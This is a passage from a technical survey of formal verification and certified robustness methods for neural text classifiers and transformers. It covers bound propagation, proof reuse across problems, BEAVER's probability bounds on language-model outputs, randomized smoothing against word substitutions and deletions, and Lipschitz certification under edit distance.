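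Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the same two planes in another way. The larger of two lower bounds a and b is also a lower bound, and it equals a + ReLU(b − a). In the example, this is ReLU(x + y − 1). This bound is tighter than either plane but not linear. Propagating it exactly through many operations would take exponential time, so they apply the linear bounds that verifiers already use for ReLU.

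One version of their method chooses a plane by a rule based on the range of the ReLU's input, and another searches for the best bounds by gradient descent. For λ between 0 and 1, the line λp lies below ReLU(p), which gives the lower bound λ(x + y − 1) again. The search therefore appears to cover the same planes as Huang and colleagues' mixtures for a single product. The advantage of the ReLU form is that other techniques for ReLU networks may carry over to transformers.

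Liu and colleagues ran 140 verification tasks on each of ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a compact version of BERT. They report that their method was clearly more precise than Shi and colleagues' on most of the 1,400 tasks, but somewhat slower. The tasks again allowed word embeddings to vary within balls around their original values.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which extends zonotopes to represent balls as well as boxes. According to Huang and colleagues, DeepT is considerably faster than Shi and colleagues' backward method but does not certify more.

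### When the exact worst case is computable

All these verifiers are incomplete. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) studies when the worst case of a single attention head can be computed exactly.

Suppose that the query is fixed. Let wᵢ be exp(qₙ · kᵢ), and let hᵢ be the part of word i's value that matters for the quantity we want to bound. The head's output is the average of the hᵢ with weights wᵢ, and it is at least θ exactly when

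Σ wᵢ(hᵢ − θ) ≥ 0.

Each word contributes its own term to this sum, so we can choose the worst substitute for each word separately. For any query, the largest θ for which the sum can still reach zero is the exact maximum output over the listed substitutions. If the last word can change too, we repeat the calculation for each of its substitutes and take the largest result.

If at most δ substitutions are allowed, the test can make only the δ changes that raise the sum most. In the "A B" example, where all weights are equal, one substitution makes the sum (1 − θ) + (0 − θ), which is zero at θ = 0.5. This is the true maximum, which the box around the stored values overestimated as 1. But the calculation covers only one output of one head, and a deeper network needs bounds on many outputs together.

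The problem becomes much harder if the words can vary over boxes and the query varies with them. Ataei proves that computing the worst case is NP-hard even with two words. If the scores can also move by a constant amount, even approximating it is intractable in general. The difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by varying keys, not from the softmax. This is a reason to calculate separately for each possible last word when there are only a few.

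For continuous changes, Ataei bounds an attention head's output with a conic program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. The bound's error shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter. With interval bounds, halving the radius only halves the error. The output's true range also halves, so the error relative to that range stays the same.

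Ataei tested the method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers. The bounds were tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. These results cover individual heads and do not certify the model's predictions. Ataei also applied the changes after layer normalization, so the bounds did not have to account for that operation.

*Are Transformers More Robust?* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact method for verifying whole transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax. Sparsemax can give words a weight of exactly zero. The method expresses the search for the smallest harmful change as a mixed-integer program. In tests on lane-departure warnings for cars, transformers were not necessarily more robust than simpler networks.

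### Which methods cover discrete changes

Most of these verifiers do not start from a list of variants. Zhang notes that methods for balls extend naturally to word substitutions, but a ball must be large enough to contain every substitute. Huang and colleagues left out tests with more than three changed positions because the certified radii would have been too small to compare usefully. Balls that small would probably exclude most synonyms.

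Deletions have been studied less. Zhang's thesis cites a 2020 paper by Welbl and colleagues, *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, which uses interval bounds to verify a decomposable attention model. In its basic form, this model compares two sentences without using word order, so deleting a word does not shift any position encodings.

| Method | Network | Changes covered |
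|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, 2019 | attention model for sentence pairs | any number of listed substitutions |
| Xu and colleagues, 2020 | one-layer transformer | substitutions within a budget |
| Welbl and colleagues, 2020 | decomposable attention model | deletions |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2024 | one-layer transformer without layer normalization | duplications and substitutions within budgets; deletions in theory |
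| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | transformers with up to three layers | balls around embeddings |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | ten transformers, including TinyBERT | balls around embeddings |
| Ataei, 2026 | single heads of GPT-2 small | listed substitutions in theory; continuous changes in the tests |

Xu and colleagues' dynamic program avoids the budget problem by counting changes in a sum over words instead of in stored keys, but it cannot handle changes in length. None of the methods in the table has certified a transformer with more than one layer against deletions or duplications.

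## Reusing work across verification problems

The table that ARC fills serves a single text and its variants. Some verifiers also carry results from one problem to another, where the input is different or someone has changed the network. Whether this is sound depends on what the verifier has stored:

| Stored result | Example | Reuse is sound if |
|---|---|---|
| Exact intermediate state | the hidden state after "to the" | the network and all the words read so far are the same |
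| Bound that covers a set | the box for the states after "to the movie", "to the film" and "to the movies" | the calculation is the same and every new case lies in the set that the bound covers |
| Finished proof | "every vector in this region at layer 3 leads to the label positive" | the new vectors at layer 3 lie in the region, and the later layers and the label are the same |

A bound still holds if the set shrinks, for instance if someone removes "movies" from the synonym list. If someone adds "picture", the old bound holds only if the embedding of "picture" already lies in the box around the other three words. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* considers this problem for self-driving cars, where newly encountered examples enlarge the set of inputs a proof must cover and further training changes the network.

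A finished proof is easier to reuse because it concerns only the later layers and doesn't depend on which input produced the vectors that reach them.

### Sharing a proof between inputs

Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues used this property in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2022), first released as *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021). Their method stores templates. Each template T is a region at some layer k for which a verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the correct label. For a new set of inputs, the verifier computes bounds Q only up to layer k. If Q lies inside T, so does every vector the new inputs can produce at layer k, and the proof is complete. With boxes, this check takes two comparisons per neuron.

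The "great plot" network shows how this works. Its hidden layer had h₁ in [0.5, 0.9] and h₂ in [0, 0.3], and its loss was h₂ − h₁. We can widen this box to

h₁ in [0.45, 2] and h₂ in [0, 0.4],

because the loss is then still at most 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05. This wider box is the template. Now take two new positive reviews. In "brilliant cast", the first word's embedding lies in [0.9, 1.1] and the second's in [0.2, 0.3]. In "wonderful script", they lie in [1.1, 1.2] and [0.2, 0.35].

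| Review | h₁ | h₂ | Inside the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| brilliant cast | [0.6, 0.9] | [0.05, 0.35] | yes |
| wonderful script | [0.75, 1.0] | [0.15, 0.5] | no |

The template certifies "brilliant cast" without any further calculation. It doesn't match "wonderful script", so the verifier has to finish the ordinary calculation, which gives U = 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 and also certifies the review. A failed match adds time to the verification but never changes its result.

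To build a template for an image, the verifier first searches for the largest numerical ball around the image that it can certify. It then takes the box at layer k and widens it as long as verification still succeeds through the remaining layers. Several smaller balls, each covering only part of the image, give a more varied set of templates.

The method suits cases where one image produces many related problems. For example, a 2 × 2 patch can sit at 729 positions in an MNIST digit, and each position is a separate problem with the same correct label. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that the original method reduced the computation needed for verification by a factor of up to 2.9 but was of limited use for convolutional layers.

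### When a template saves time

Looking up a template takes time even when it doesn't match. Das and colleagues express the verification time, relative to verifying without templates, as

1 + c − ρ · (L − k)/L,

where L is the number of layers and ρ is the match rate, the share of problems whose bounds lie inside a template at layer k. The overhead c includes the time to build the templates, spread over all the problems, and the time to compare each problem with them. The formula assumes that every layer takes equally long.

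Suppose a network has seven layers and the overhead is 0.1. A template after layer 2 saves time if more than 14% of problems match it, and one after layer 5 saves time if more than 35% do. Verification is about 1.5 times as fast if 60% match at layer 2, but only 1.2 times as fast if 90% match at layer 5, because most of the work is done before the template is checked.

In an LSTM, proofs are hard to share between texts because the calculation remaining after any word depends on all the words still to come. Another review can reuse a proof that starts after the third word only if it continues with the same words and the same permitted changes. Any review with the same label can reuse a proof that starts after the last word, but that proof covers only the few layers that turn the hidden state into a label.

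Match rates depend heavily on the network. Das and colleagues explain much of the variation by counting stable neurons. A ReLU neuron is stable for a problem if its input interval doesn't cross zero, so that ReLU either passes the whole interval through unchanged or sets it to zero. If a neuron is unstable in one problem, it is also unstable in any template that contains that problem's box. When different problems make different neurons unstable, a template that covers all of those problems has many unstable neurons. Each one loosens the bounds, so the verifier probably can't prove the template.

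In seven-layer networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, match rates were generally higher in later layers and after certified training. Stability doesn't guarantee a match. In the early layers of some CIFAR-10 networks, the same neurons stayed stable across most problems, but few problems matched.

Their tool, FastCert, tries a sample of 200 problems for each image before verification and uses the results to choose which layers get templates and how many, or to turn templates off. The main test covered a discrete change in which any three pixels may take any value. An MNIST image has about 80 million sets of three pixels, so the verifiers in the test, Calzone and CoVerD, allow larger groups of pixels to change at once. A proof for a group covers every set of three inside it. This still produces many problems, and Das and colleagues used up to 75,000 per image.

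The table compares FastCert with a fixed policy of one template at layers 2 and 3. The verifier used zonotopes, and Calzone chose the groups of pixels:

| Data and training | Match rate, fixed policy | Match rate, FastCert | Speed-up, fixed policy | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, certified for patches | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91 | 2.10 |
| MNIST, certified for patches, convolutional | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
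| MNIST, adversarial | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91 | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, certified for patches | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

(The match rates appear to count only problems that the verifier could prove. A match is itself a proof, yet the 98.6% in the first row exceeds the 88.4% of problems proved for that network.)

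Verification of the convolutional network sped up almost not at all despite a match rate of about 70%, because its templates are in the late layers, where little work remains to be skipped. Where templates didn't help, the fixed policy slowed verification by 10.1% on average, while FastCert slowed it by 1.6%. Over all 48 combinations of network, verifier and abstract domain, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy. This gain is modest, and FastCert's main benefit may be avoiding the slowdowns.

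### Reusing a proof after the network changes

Developers often alter a network after training. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and pruning removes some weights. Either change can invalidate a template, because its proof used the old weights in the later layers.

Ugare, Singh and Misailovic (2022), in *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks*, adjust the templates instead of building new ones. In the "great plot" network, suppose that rounding the last layer's weights changes the loss to 1.1h₂ − 0.95h₁. The upper bound on the loss over the old template is then 0.44 − 0.4275 = 0.0125, so the proof fails. Lowering the template's limit on h₂ from 0.4 to 0.35 reduces the bound to −0.0425 and makes the template valid again. If the first layer is unchanged, "brilliant cast" still fits inside the adjusted template.

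Their tool, FANC, therefore keeps the approximate shape of each template and rechecks the adjusted template on the new network. The new network's early layers must produce bounds that lie inside the template, and the property must still hold when the template is propagated through the later layers. FANC proves as many properties as the underlying verifier, DeepZ, which uses zonotopes. In tests on image classifiers, it was up to 4.1 times as fast as DeepZ for quantized networks, with a median of 1.55. For pruned networks, the maximum was 2.8 and the median 1.48.

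Complete verifiers produce a different kind of reusable proof. When their bounds are too loose, they split the problem into cases. In the "great plot" network, the input to the second ReLU runs from −0.2 to 0.3. If it is negative, h₂ = 0 and the loss is at most −0.5. If it is zero or more, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the loss simplifies to −0.5x₁ + 3x₂ − 0.8, which is at most −0.3. The split gives the exact maximum of −0.3, compared with −0.2 from intervals alone. Harder problems need many splits, which form a tree.

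IVAN, the tool from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), reuses this tree when the network changes and recomputes the bounds for every leaf. Reusing the tree is sound because each ReLU's input is either negative or not, whatever the weights are, so the leaves still cover all cases. If verification fails at a leaf on the new network, IVAN splits that leaf further, so the tool remains complete.

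Reusing the tree saves work because the verifier can skip the inner nodes, where the bounds failed the first time. In an example from the paper, the original proof needed nine bound calculations and the reused tree needed five. IVAN also removes splits that barely improved the bounds, which cut the calculations in the example to three. When it needs new splits, it prefers those that worked well on the old network.

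Ugare and colleagues prove that the same tree suffices if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough. Let d be the smallest lead that the old proof established for the correct label over a particular rival, and let η be the greatest length of the vector that enters the last layer. The squares of all the weight changes, added together, must then have a square root of at most

d/(√2 · η).

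For d = 0.5 and η = 5, the limit is about 0.07. Practical updates usually change every layer, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but IVAN still sped up verification in experiments. The geometric mean speed-up was 2.4 times for image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS-XU, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions.

Larger changes to the weights reduced the benefit. For the five image classifiers, rounding the weights to 16 bits gave overall speed-ups of 1.87 to 4.43 times, while coarser rounding to 8 bits gave 1.25 to 2.02 times. Reusing the tree without removing any splits slowed verification of one 8-bit network to 0.75 times the original speed. The speed-up also depended on the difficulty of the problem. On one 16-bit network, the time for a single hard problem fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, while 83 easy problems gained little or became slightly slower. Those 83 took only 16 seconds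 in total, so the slowdowns hardly affected the overall time.

Neither FANC nor IVAN was tested on recurrent networks or text. Their approach could still help after someone quantizes an ARC-trained LSTM, but an LSTM uses the same weights at every step. Quantizing them changes the calculation at every word, so a template in the middle of a text would need to be checked again through all the words that follow.

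### BEAVER and the responses of a language model

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree of prefixes for a different problem. It bounds the probability that a language model's response meets a condition, such as containing no private email address. The model produces a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token.

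BEAVER keeps the prompt fixed and considers the model's possible outputs, so its bounds don't cover changes to the input. Its tree branches wherever the model could choose a different token, while ARC's branches wherever a rule permits a change to the input. BEAVER would need nine trees to cover nine variants of a prompt.

The probability of a response or prefix s = t₁ … tₙ, given the prompt p, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

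μ(s) = P(t₁ | p) · P(t₂ | p t₁) · … · P(tₙ | p t₁ … tₙ₋₁).

BEAVER sorts the leaves of the tree into three groups: complete responses that satisfy the condition, complete responses that violate it, and undecided leaves. The bounds are

lower bound = sum of μ(s) over the satisfying leaves

upper bound = lower bound + sum of μ(s) over the undecided leaves.

The upper bound also equals one minus the probability of the violating leaves. Suppose the satisfying leaves have total probability 0.3, the violating leaves 0.2, and a single undecided prefix 0.5. The true probability then lies between 0.3 and 0.8, so the bounds are sound but loose. If the model continues the prefix to a satisfying response with probability 0.6 and to a violating one with probability 0.4, this adds 0.3 to the satisfying total and 0.2 to the violating total. Both bounds then equal 0.6.

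At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable undecided leaf. If the leaf is a prefix, one run of the model gives the probabilities of all its continuations. If it is a complete response, a program checks whether it meets the condition. BEAVER stops when every undecided leaf has a probability of at most ε.

BEAVER reaches this point in the fewest runs possible for a method that extends one prefix per run. Any such method must extend every prefix with a probability above ε, and BEAVER extends only those, because a prefix is always at least as probable as its continuations. Fewer than 1/ε prefixes of any given length can have a probability above ε, since their probabilities sum to at most one. But many small leaves can remain undecided. For example, a hundred undecided leaves with a probability of 0.005 each create a gap of 0.5 between the bounds.

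Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They called a prompt risky if the model satisfies the condition with a probability below 0.9, and safe otherwise. The comparison method draws random responses and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds are sound too. Each cell gives the number of prompts, out of 300, that the method proved risky, proved safe or left open:

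| Condition and model | BEAVER: risky, safe, open | Random responses: risky, safe, open |
|---|---|---|
| No toxic text, Gemma-3-12B | 281, 1, 18 | 52, 0, 248 |
| No toxic text, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 93, 74, 133 | 4, 64, 232 |
| No insecure code, Gemma-3-12B | 117, 59, 124 | 95, 31, 174 |
| No insecure code, Llama-3.3-70B | 155, 25, 120 | 130, 21, 149 |

Across the five models, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky for toxicity as the method using random responses, which took 4.4 times as many runs. For insecure code, these factors were only 1.2 and 1.5. On the privacy task, where responses had at most 16 tokens, both methods classified prompts similarly, but the method using random responses took 13 times as many runs.

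Responses in the other two tasks had at most 32 tokens, far fewer than a typical language model answer. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, BEAVER reached its stopping point on all 300 prompts, yet the average lower and upper bounds were still 0.03 and 0.32. BEAVER also needs the model's token probabilities and a program to evaluate each response. If a toxicity classifier misclassifies a text, the bounds are correct only for the classifier's definition of toxicity.

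### Memory and reuse rates

Storage is rarely the main limit on these methods. For the 20-word sentence with four synonyms per word and a budget of two substitutions, exact sharing stores 22,141 states and ARC stores 60 boxes. In an LSTM with 100-dimensional vectors, each hidden state takes 200 numbers. At four bytes per number, the states take about 18 megabytes and the boxes about 0.1. A template for a layer of 200 neurons needs only 400 numbers. BEAVER's tree stayed below about 5 megabytes per prompt, although the model's stored keys and values presumably take additional memory.

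| Method | How often it reuses a stored result | When reuse saves little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sharing and ARC | at every step after the first | the variants differ from the first word |
| Templates | for 0% to 99% of problems | few problems match, or the template comes late in the network |
| IVAN | at every leaf of the old tree | the problem is easy, or the weights change a lot |
| BEAVER | whenever it extends a prefix | probability is spread over many long responses |

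Of these methods, only templates require a search that can fail. ARC's recurrence specifies exactly which table entries to use, and BEAVER always extends a leaf already in its tree. Whether a template lookup succeeds depends on how similar two problems are, which is why FastCert tests a sample first.

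## Guarantees from random sampling and from Lipschitz constants

ARC and the other verifiers for input changes propagate ranges of values through the network, so they need a sound rule for every operation. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, which makes it practical for large models, but its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and holds only with a stated confidence. Lipschitz methods give deterministic guarantees, using a single bound on how much one edit can change the network's scores.

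### Certifying a vote

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from an existing one, the base classifier f. To label a text x, the smoothed classifier draws many random copies Z of x, runs f on each and returns the most common answer. The vote share of a label c is

g(x, c) = the probability that f(Z) = c.

Two similar texts produce many of the same random copies, and f labels a copy the same way whichever text it came from. So the two texts must have close vote shares, even if f labels the texts themselves differently.

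Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, applied this idea to synonym substitutions. They give each word w a perturbation set P(w), and a random copy replaces every word with a member of its set, each equally likely. A word and its synonyms have perturbation sets of the same size. If an attacker replaces w with a synonym w′, the overlap of the two sets is

|P(w) ∩ P(w′)| / |P(w)|.

The share of x's random copies that a variant x′ can also produce is the product of the overlaps for the replaced words. Call this share 1 − q. The copies in common contribute the same votes to both texts, so only the remaining share q can differ, and no label's vote share can change by more than q. In the worst case, the correct label y loses q and its strongest rival c gains q. The correct label still wins if

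g(x, y) − g(x, c) − 2q > 0.

For each word, the method finds the synonym with the smallest overlap. It then computes q from the δ smallest of these overlaps to cover every variant within a budget of δ. Ye and colleagues prove that no tighter bound can be derived from the two vote shares alone.

Suppose that in "great plot", the perturbation sets of "great" and "superb" share 90 of their 100 words, and those of "plot" and "story" share 95. If both words may change, then q = 1 − 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.145. If only one may change, q = 0.1.

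Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so the method estimates them from n random copies and subtracts an allowance for sampling error. With m labels and an error probability of α, the allowance is

2 · √((log(1/α) + log m) / 2n).

Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies and α = 0.01, which makes the allowance 0.046 for two labels.

| Vote shares | Words that may change | Lead − 2q | After the allowance | Certified |
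|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.20 | two | 0.31 | 0.264 | yes |
| 0.62 and 0.38 | two | −0.05 | −0.096 | no |
| 0.62 and 0.38 | one | 0.04 | −0.006 | no |

In the last row, the condition holds for the estimated shares, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. With 10,000 copies and the same shares, the allowance would fall to 0.033 and the method would certify the text.

The 1% is the chance that an unlucky sample certifies a text that fails the condition. A correct certificate covers every variant, so the 1% is not a share of variants that may get a different label. The certificate applies to the exact vote shares, but in use the classifier estimates them by sampling, so it can still return the wrong label for a variant whose vote is nearly tied.

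### Perturbation sets for unlimited substitutions

If every word may change, q grows quickly with the length of the text. For a 200-word text with an overlap of 0.99 for each word, the two texts would share only 13% of their copies, and 2q would be 1.73, which is more than the maximum possible lead of 1.

Ye and colleagues avoid this by building the perturbation sets from groups of words linked through chains of synonyms, so that a synonym's synonyms join the same group. If a group has at most K words, the whole group is the perturbation set of each member. Replacing one member with another then leaves the distribution of random copies unchanged, so the overlap is exactly 1. In larger groups, each word's set contains only its K nearest neighbours.

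A larger K makes more groups complete but adds more noise. The table shows the effect on a convolutional network for IMDB reviews in which every word may change (in percent):

| K | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unchanged text | 88.47 | 88.48 | 88.09 | 84.83 | 67.54 |
| Certified accuracy | 65.58 | 77.32 | 81.16 | 79.98 | 65.13 |

The better of the two interval methods from 2019 certified 79.74% in the same setting. On Amazon reviews, which have five labels, SAFER certified 24.92% and the interval method certified 14.00%. SAFER also certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews with BERT as the base classifier, which the 2019 interval methods could not handle.

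### Deleting words at random

SAFER's random copies have as many words as the original, so texts of different lengths never share a copy. *RS-Del* (2023) introduced smoothing by random deletion, which deletes each input symbol with probability p and has the base classifier label what remains. Deletion can reduce both "to the movie" and "to a film" to "to". Smoothing with deletion can therefore certify insertions and substitutions as well as deletions.

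To derive the bound, take two texts x and x′ and a list of words z that appears in both in the same order. Let a be the number of words in x outside z, and b the number in x′ outside z. With probability pᵃ, all the extra words of x drop out, and what remains is a random copy of z. If we assume that every other copy of x votes for y, we get

g(x, y) ≤ pᵃ · g(z, y) + 1 − pᵃ.

For x′ we assume the opposite, that its other copies never vote for y:

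g(x′, y) ≥ pᵇ · g(z, y).

Combining the two inequalities gives

g(x′, y) ≥ pᵇ⁻ᵃ · (g(x, y) − 1 + pᵃ).

Suppose that p = 0.9 and y has 95% of the vote. After one deletion y keeps at least 94.4%, after one insertion 85.5%, and after one substitution 85%. Substitutions have the worst bound because they count in both a and b. With two labels, any r edits are therefore safe if

g(x, y) − 1 + pʳ > ½.

In the example, this holds for up to five edits. Even a unanimous vote cannot certify more than six, because 0.9⁷ is below ½. Increasing p to 0.95 raises the limit to 13 but halves the number of words left for the base classifier.

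### Adapting the deletion rate to the length

A long text can lose a larger share of its words and still be recognisable. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore increase the deletion rate with the number of words N:

rate = max(0.9, 1 − k/N).

For IMDB, where reviews average 231 words, k is 23. A 460-word review has a rate of 0.95, so it keeps 23 words on average, about as many as a 231-word review keeps at a rate of 0.9.

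This complicates the proof, because an insertion or deletion changes the length and hence the rate, so the two texts produce the same remainders of z with different probabilities. Huang and colleagues handle this by assuming the worst-case base classifier, which answers correctly on exactly the remainders that become rarer after the edit. The resulting bound depends only on the vote share, the two lengths and the number of shared words. To check r edits, it is enough to try every split among insertions, deletions and substitutions, which gives 21 cases for five edits.

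A second version, AdaptDel+, groups texts by length and searches for the best number of words to keep for each group. This calibration took 8 to 12 hours per dataset on one graphics processor.

Huang and colleagues tested both versions with RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on reviews from Yelp and IMDB, emails from SpamAssassin and news articles from LUN. They used 1,000 random copies to predict each label and 4,000 to certify it, with an error probability of 5%. Each cell gives accuracy on unchanged texts in percent, then the mean certified radius in word edits, where a misclassified text counts as zero:

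| Data | Mean words | No smoothing | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, five labels | 134 | 69.25 | 58.57; 0.75 | 56.98; 0.99 | 56.22; 0.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 228 | 98.02 | 97.81; 5.03 | 97.73; 6.25 | 96.93; 12.35 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.48 | 88.26; 2.35 | 87.99; 2.86 | 88.06; 2.77 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.16 | 98.20; 4.94 | 97.88; 5.65 | 95.09; 10.69 |

The paper reports an average gain in radius of over 50%. AdaptDel's gains are 14% to 32%, and the large gains come from AdaptDel+ on SpamAssassin and LUN. Much of the advantage in those large gains probably comes from deleting more words. When the minimum deletion rate rises to 95%, AdaptDel reaches a mean radius of 11.58 on SpamAssassin, with an accuracy of 97.69%. The fixed-rate comparison uses a deletion rate of only 90%, where no radius can exceed six.

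The paper also reports that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. In these tests, each further edit adds roughly six orders of magnitude to that number, so the largest increase corresponds to about five more edits.

Certifying a text with either version took 1.8 to 4.1 seconds. This is fast for 5,000 runs of RoBERTa, because removing most of the words makes each input short. A method that masks words instead, which keeps the input at full length, took 9 to 15 seconds.

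The larger radii did not make the classifier harder to fool with existing attacks. On 200 IMDB reviews, an attack that swaps words for similar ones cut AdaptDel's accuracy from 86.0% to 48.5% and the fixed-rate classifier's from 88.0% to 53.0%. The accuracy of an adversarially trained model without smoothing fell from 94.0% to 10.0%.

### A limit on the change per edit

Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance, and a short rule computes it. Write u′ and v′ for the strings u and v without their first symbols. If u and v start with the same symbol, then d(u, v) = d(u′, v′). Otherwise

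d(u, v) = 1 + min{d(u′, v), d(u, v′), d(u′, v′)}.

The distance to an empty string is the length of the other string. "Plot" and "pilots", for example, are two insertions apart.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* presents LipsLev, which certifies networks that read text character by character. Let m(x) be the lead of the correct label over a rival. A Lipschitz constant for m is a number G such that

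|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ G · d(x, x′) for all texts x and x′.

If each edit can lower the lead by at most G, then up to k edits cannot change the label when G · k is less than the original lead m(x). Since G is known in advance, one ordinary run of the network gives both m(x) and the certified radius.

To find G, LipsLev bounds how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Inner layers produce sequences of vectors, so it needs a version of edit distance for vectors. The ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty) lines up two sequences, fills gaps with zero vectors and adds up the distances between partners, using the alignment with the smallest total. Each part of the network then has its own factor:

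| Part | Largest factor |
|---|---|
| Embedding | the larger of the longest embedding and the greatest distance between two embeddings |
| Convolution | the sum of the norms of its weight matrices, one for each place in the window |
| ReLU | 1 |
| Sum over positions | 1 |
| Final scores | the norm of the difference between the two labels' weights |

G is the product of these factors. Suppose the embeddings are single numbers between −0.3 and 0.5, so their factor is 0.8. A convolution with weights 0.6 and −0.4 has a factor of 1.0. If the final factor is 1.5, then G = 1.2, and a lead of 2.7 certifies two edits.

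This argument suits convolutional networks because they apply the same weights at every position. When someone inserts a character, the outputs for later characters shift by one position but keep their values, so aligning them adds nothing to the ERP distance. The final sum does not depend on position either.

Transformers lack these properties. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so no single factor limits how much its output can change relative to a change in the input, across all inputs. Most transformers also read tokens that combine several characters, and one typing error can change how the text splits into tokens. Transformers that read single characters avoid this problem, but according to the paper, they perform poorly on tasks such as IMDB.

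### What LipsLev certifies

Ordinary training makes G too large for the method to be useful. On SST-2, the film-review sentences from the ARC experiments, G was between 129 and 2,850, depending on the vector norm, and LipsLev certified nothing. LipsLev therefore divides each layer by its factor during training, which keeps G at or below 1. This lowered accuracy on validation sentences from 86–89% to 63–67%.

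Penalising a large G during training worked no better. With the strongest penalty, one network reached a certified accuracy of 55.7%, but only because it gave almost every sentence the same label.

The main results come from networks with a single convolutional layer. On AG News, using ordinary Euclidean length, accuracy on unchanged texts was 74.80%. The other figures, also in percent, are for arbitrary character edits:

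| Distance | Attack accuracy | Exhaustive accuracy | Certified with intervals | Certified by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 |
| 2 | 46.47 | too slow to compute | not supported | 13.93 |

At a distance of one, LipsLev fails to certify about 23 percentage points of real robustness. It certified more than intervals did on AG News, but on IMDB its best result was 31.37%, compared with 61.50% for intervals on the same network.

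The same paper tested smoothing by random deletion on these networks. On AG News, smoothing certified only 4.60% of texts at a distance of one, and accuracy on unchanged texts fell to 48.20%. On SST-2 it certified 22.40%, compared with 14.57% for LipsLev. The comparison puts smoothing at a disadvantage because the networks, unlike AdaptDel's base classifiers, do not appear to have been trained on texts with missing characters.

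### The claim of a 10,000-fold speed-up

The abstract of *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* describes LipsLev as four orders of magnitude faster than existing approaches. For the AG News network in the table above, the times per text were:

| Method | Seconds | Relative to LipsLev |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 31.54 | about 3,250 times |
| Every variant, one by one | 29.12 | about 3,000 times |
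| Random deletion | 1.68 | about 170 times |
| LipsLev | 0.0097 | 1 |

The speed-up over intervals is therefore closer to three and a half orders of magnitude. Across all datasets and length measures, it ranged from about 1,100 to 165,000 times. The main text claims four to seven orders, but none of its results reaches six.

The interval baseline was also unusually slow. To cover insertions and deletions, it ran the first part of the network on every text one edit away, up to 85,686 of them, then computed an interval box containing the results. This took longer than checking every variant, which also gives an exact answer. The experiments did not include ARC, which uses a table to avoid listing the variants. LipsLev is fast, but the measured ratios are a poor estimate of its advantage over the best interval methods.

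### Choosing between the guarantees

| | ARC | SAFER | Random deletion | LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified classifier | the network itself | a vote over random substitutions | a vote over random deletions | the network itself, with rescaled layers |
| Guarantee | proof | 99% confidence per text | 95% confidence per text in the AdaptDel tests | proof |
| Changes covered | programmed transformations within budgets | listed substitutions | any word edits up to a radius | any character edits up to a radius |
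| Network evaluations | up to 18 interval steps per word for two deletions and two synonyms | 5,000 runs | 5,000 runs | one run |
| Largest models tested | LSTMs with 100-dimensional states; a one-layer transformer | BERT | RoBERTa | up to four convolutional layers |

Only the two smoothing methods extend to pretrained language models, and they need no access to the weights. Even after certification, they need a vote for every prediction, whereas an ARC-trained LSTM needs only one run. Without the vote, the base classifier has no guarantee.

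Random deletion suits long documents, while ARC's results for deletions come from single sentences. ARC's main specification allows up to two deletions and two synonym substitutions, so every input it covers is within four word edits of the original. To certify four edits by random deletion at a fixed rate p, p⁴ must exceed ½, so the classifier has to delete more than 84% of the words. That would leave about 37 words of a 230-word review, but only three of a 20-word sentence.

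### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

The certified accuracies of SAFER (87.35%) and LipsLev (38.80%) don't show which classifier is more robust, because SAFER's figure is for synonym substitutions in film reviews and LipsLev's is for typing errors in news items. Neither perturbation space contains the other. "Plt" is one edit from "plot" but appears in no synonym list, and "story" may be a listed synonym but is four edits away.

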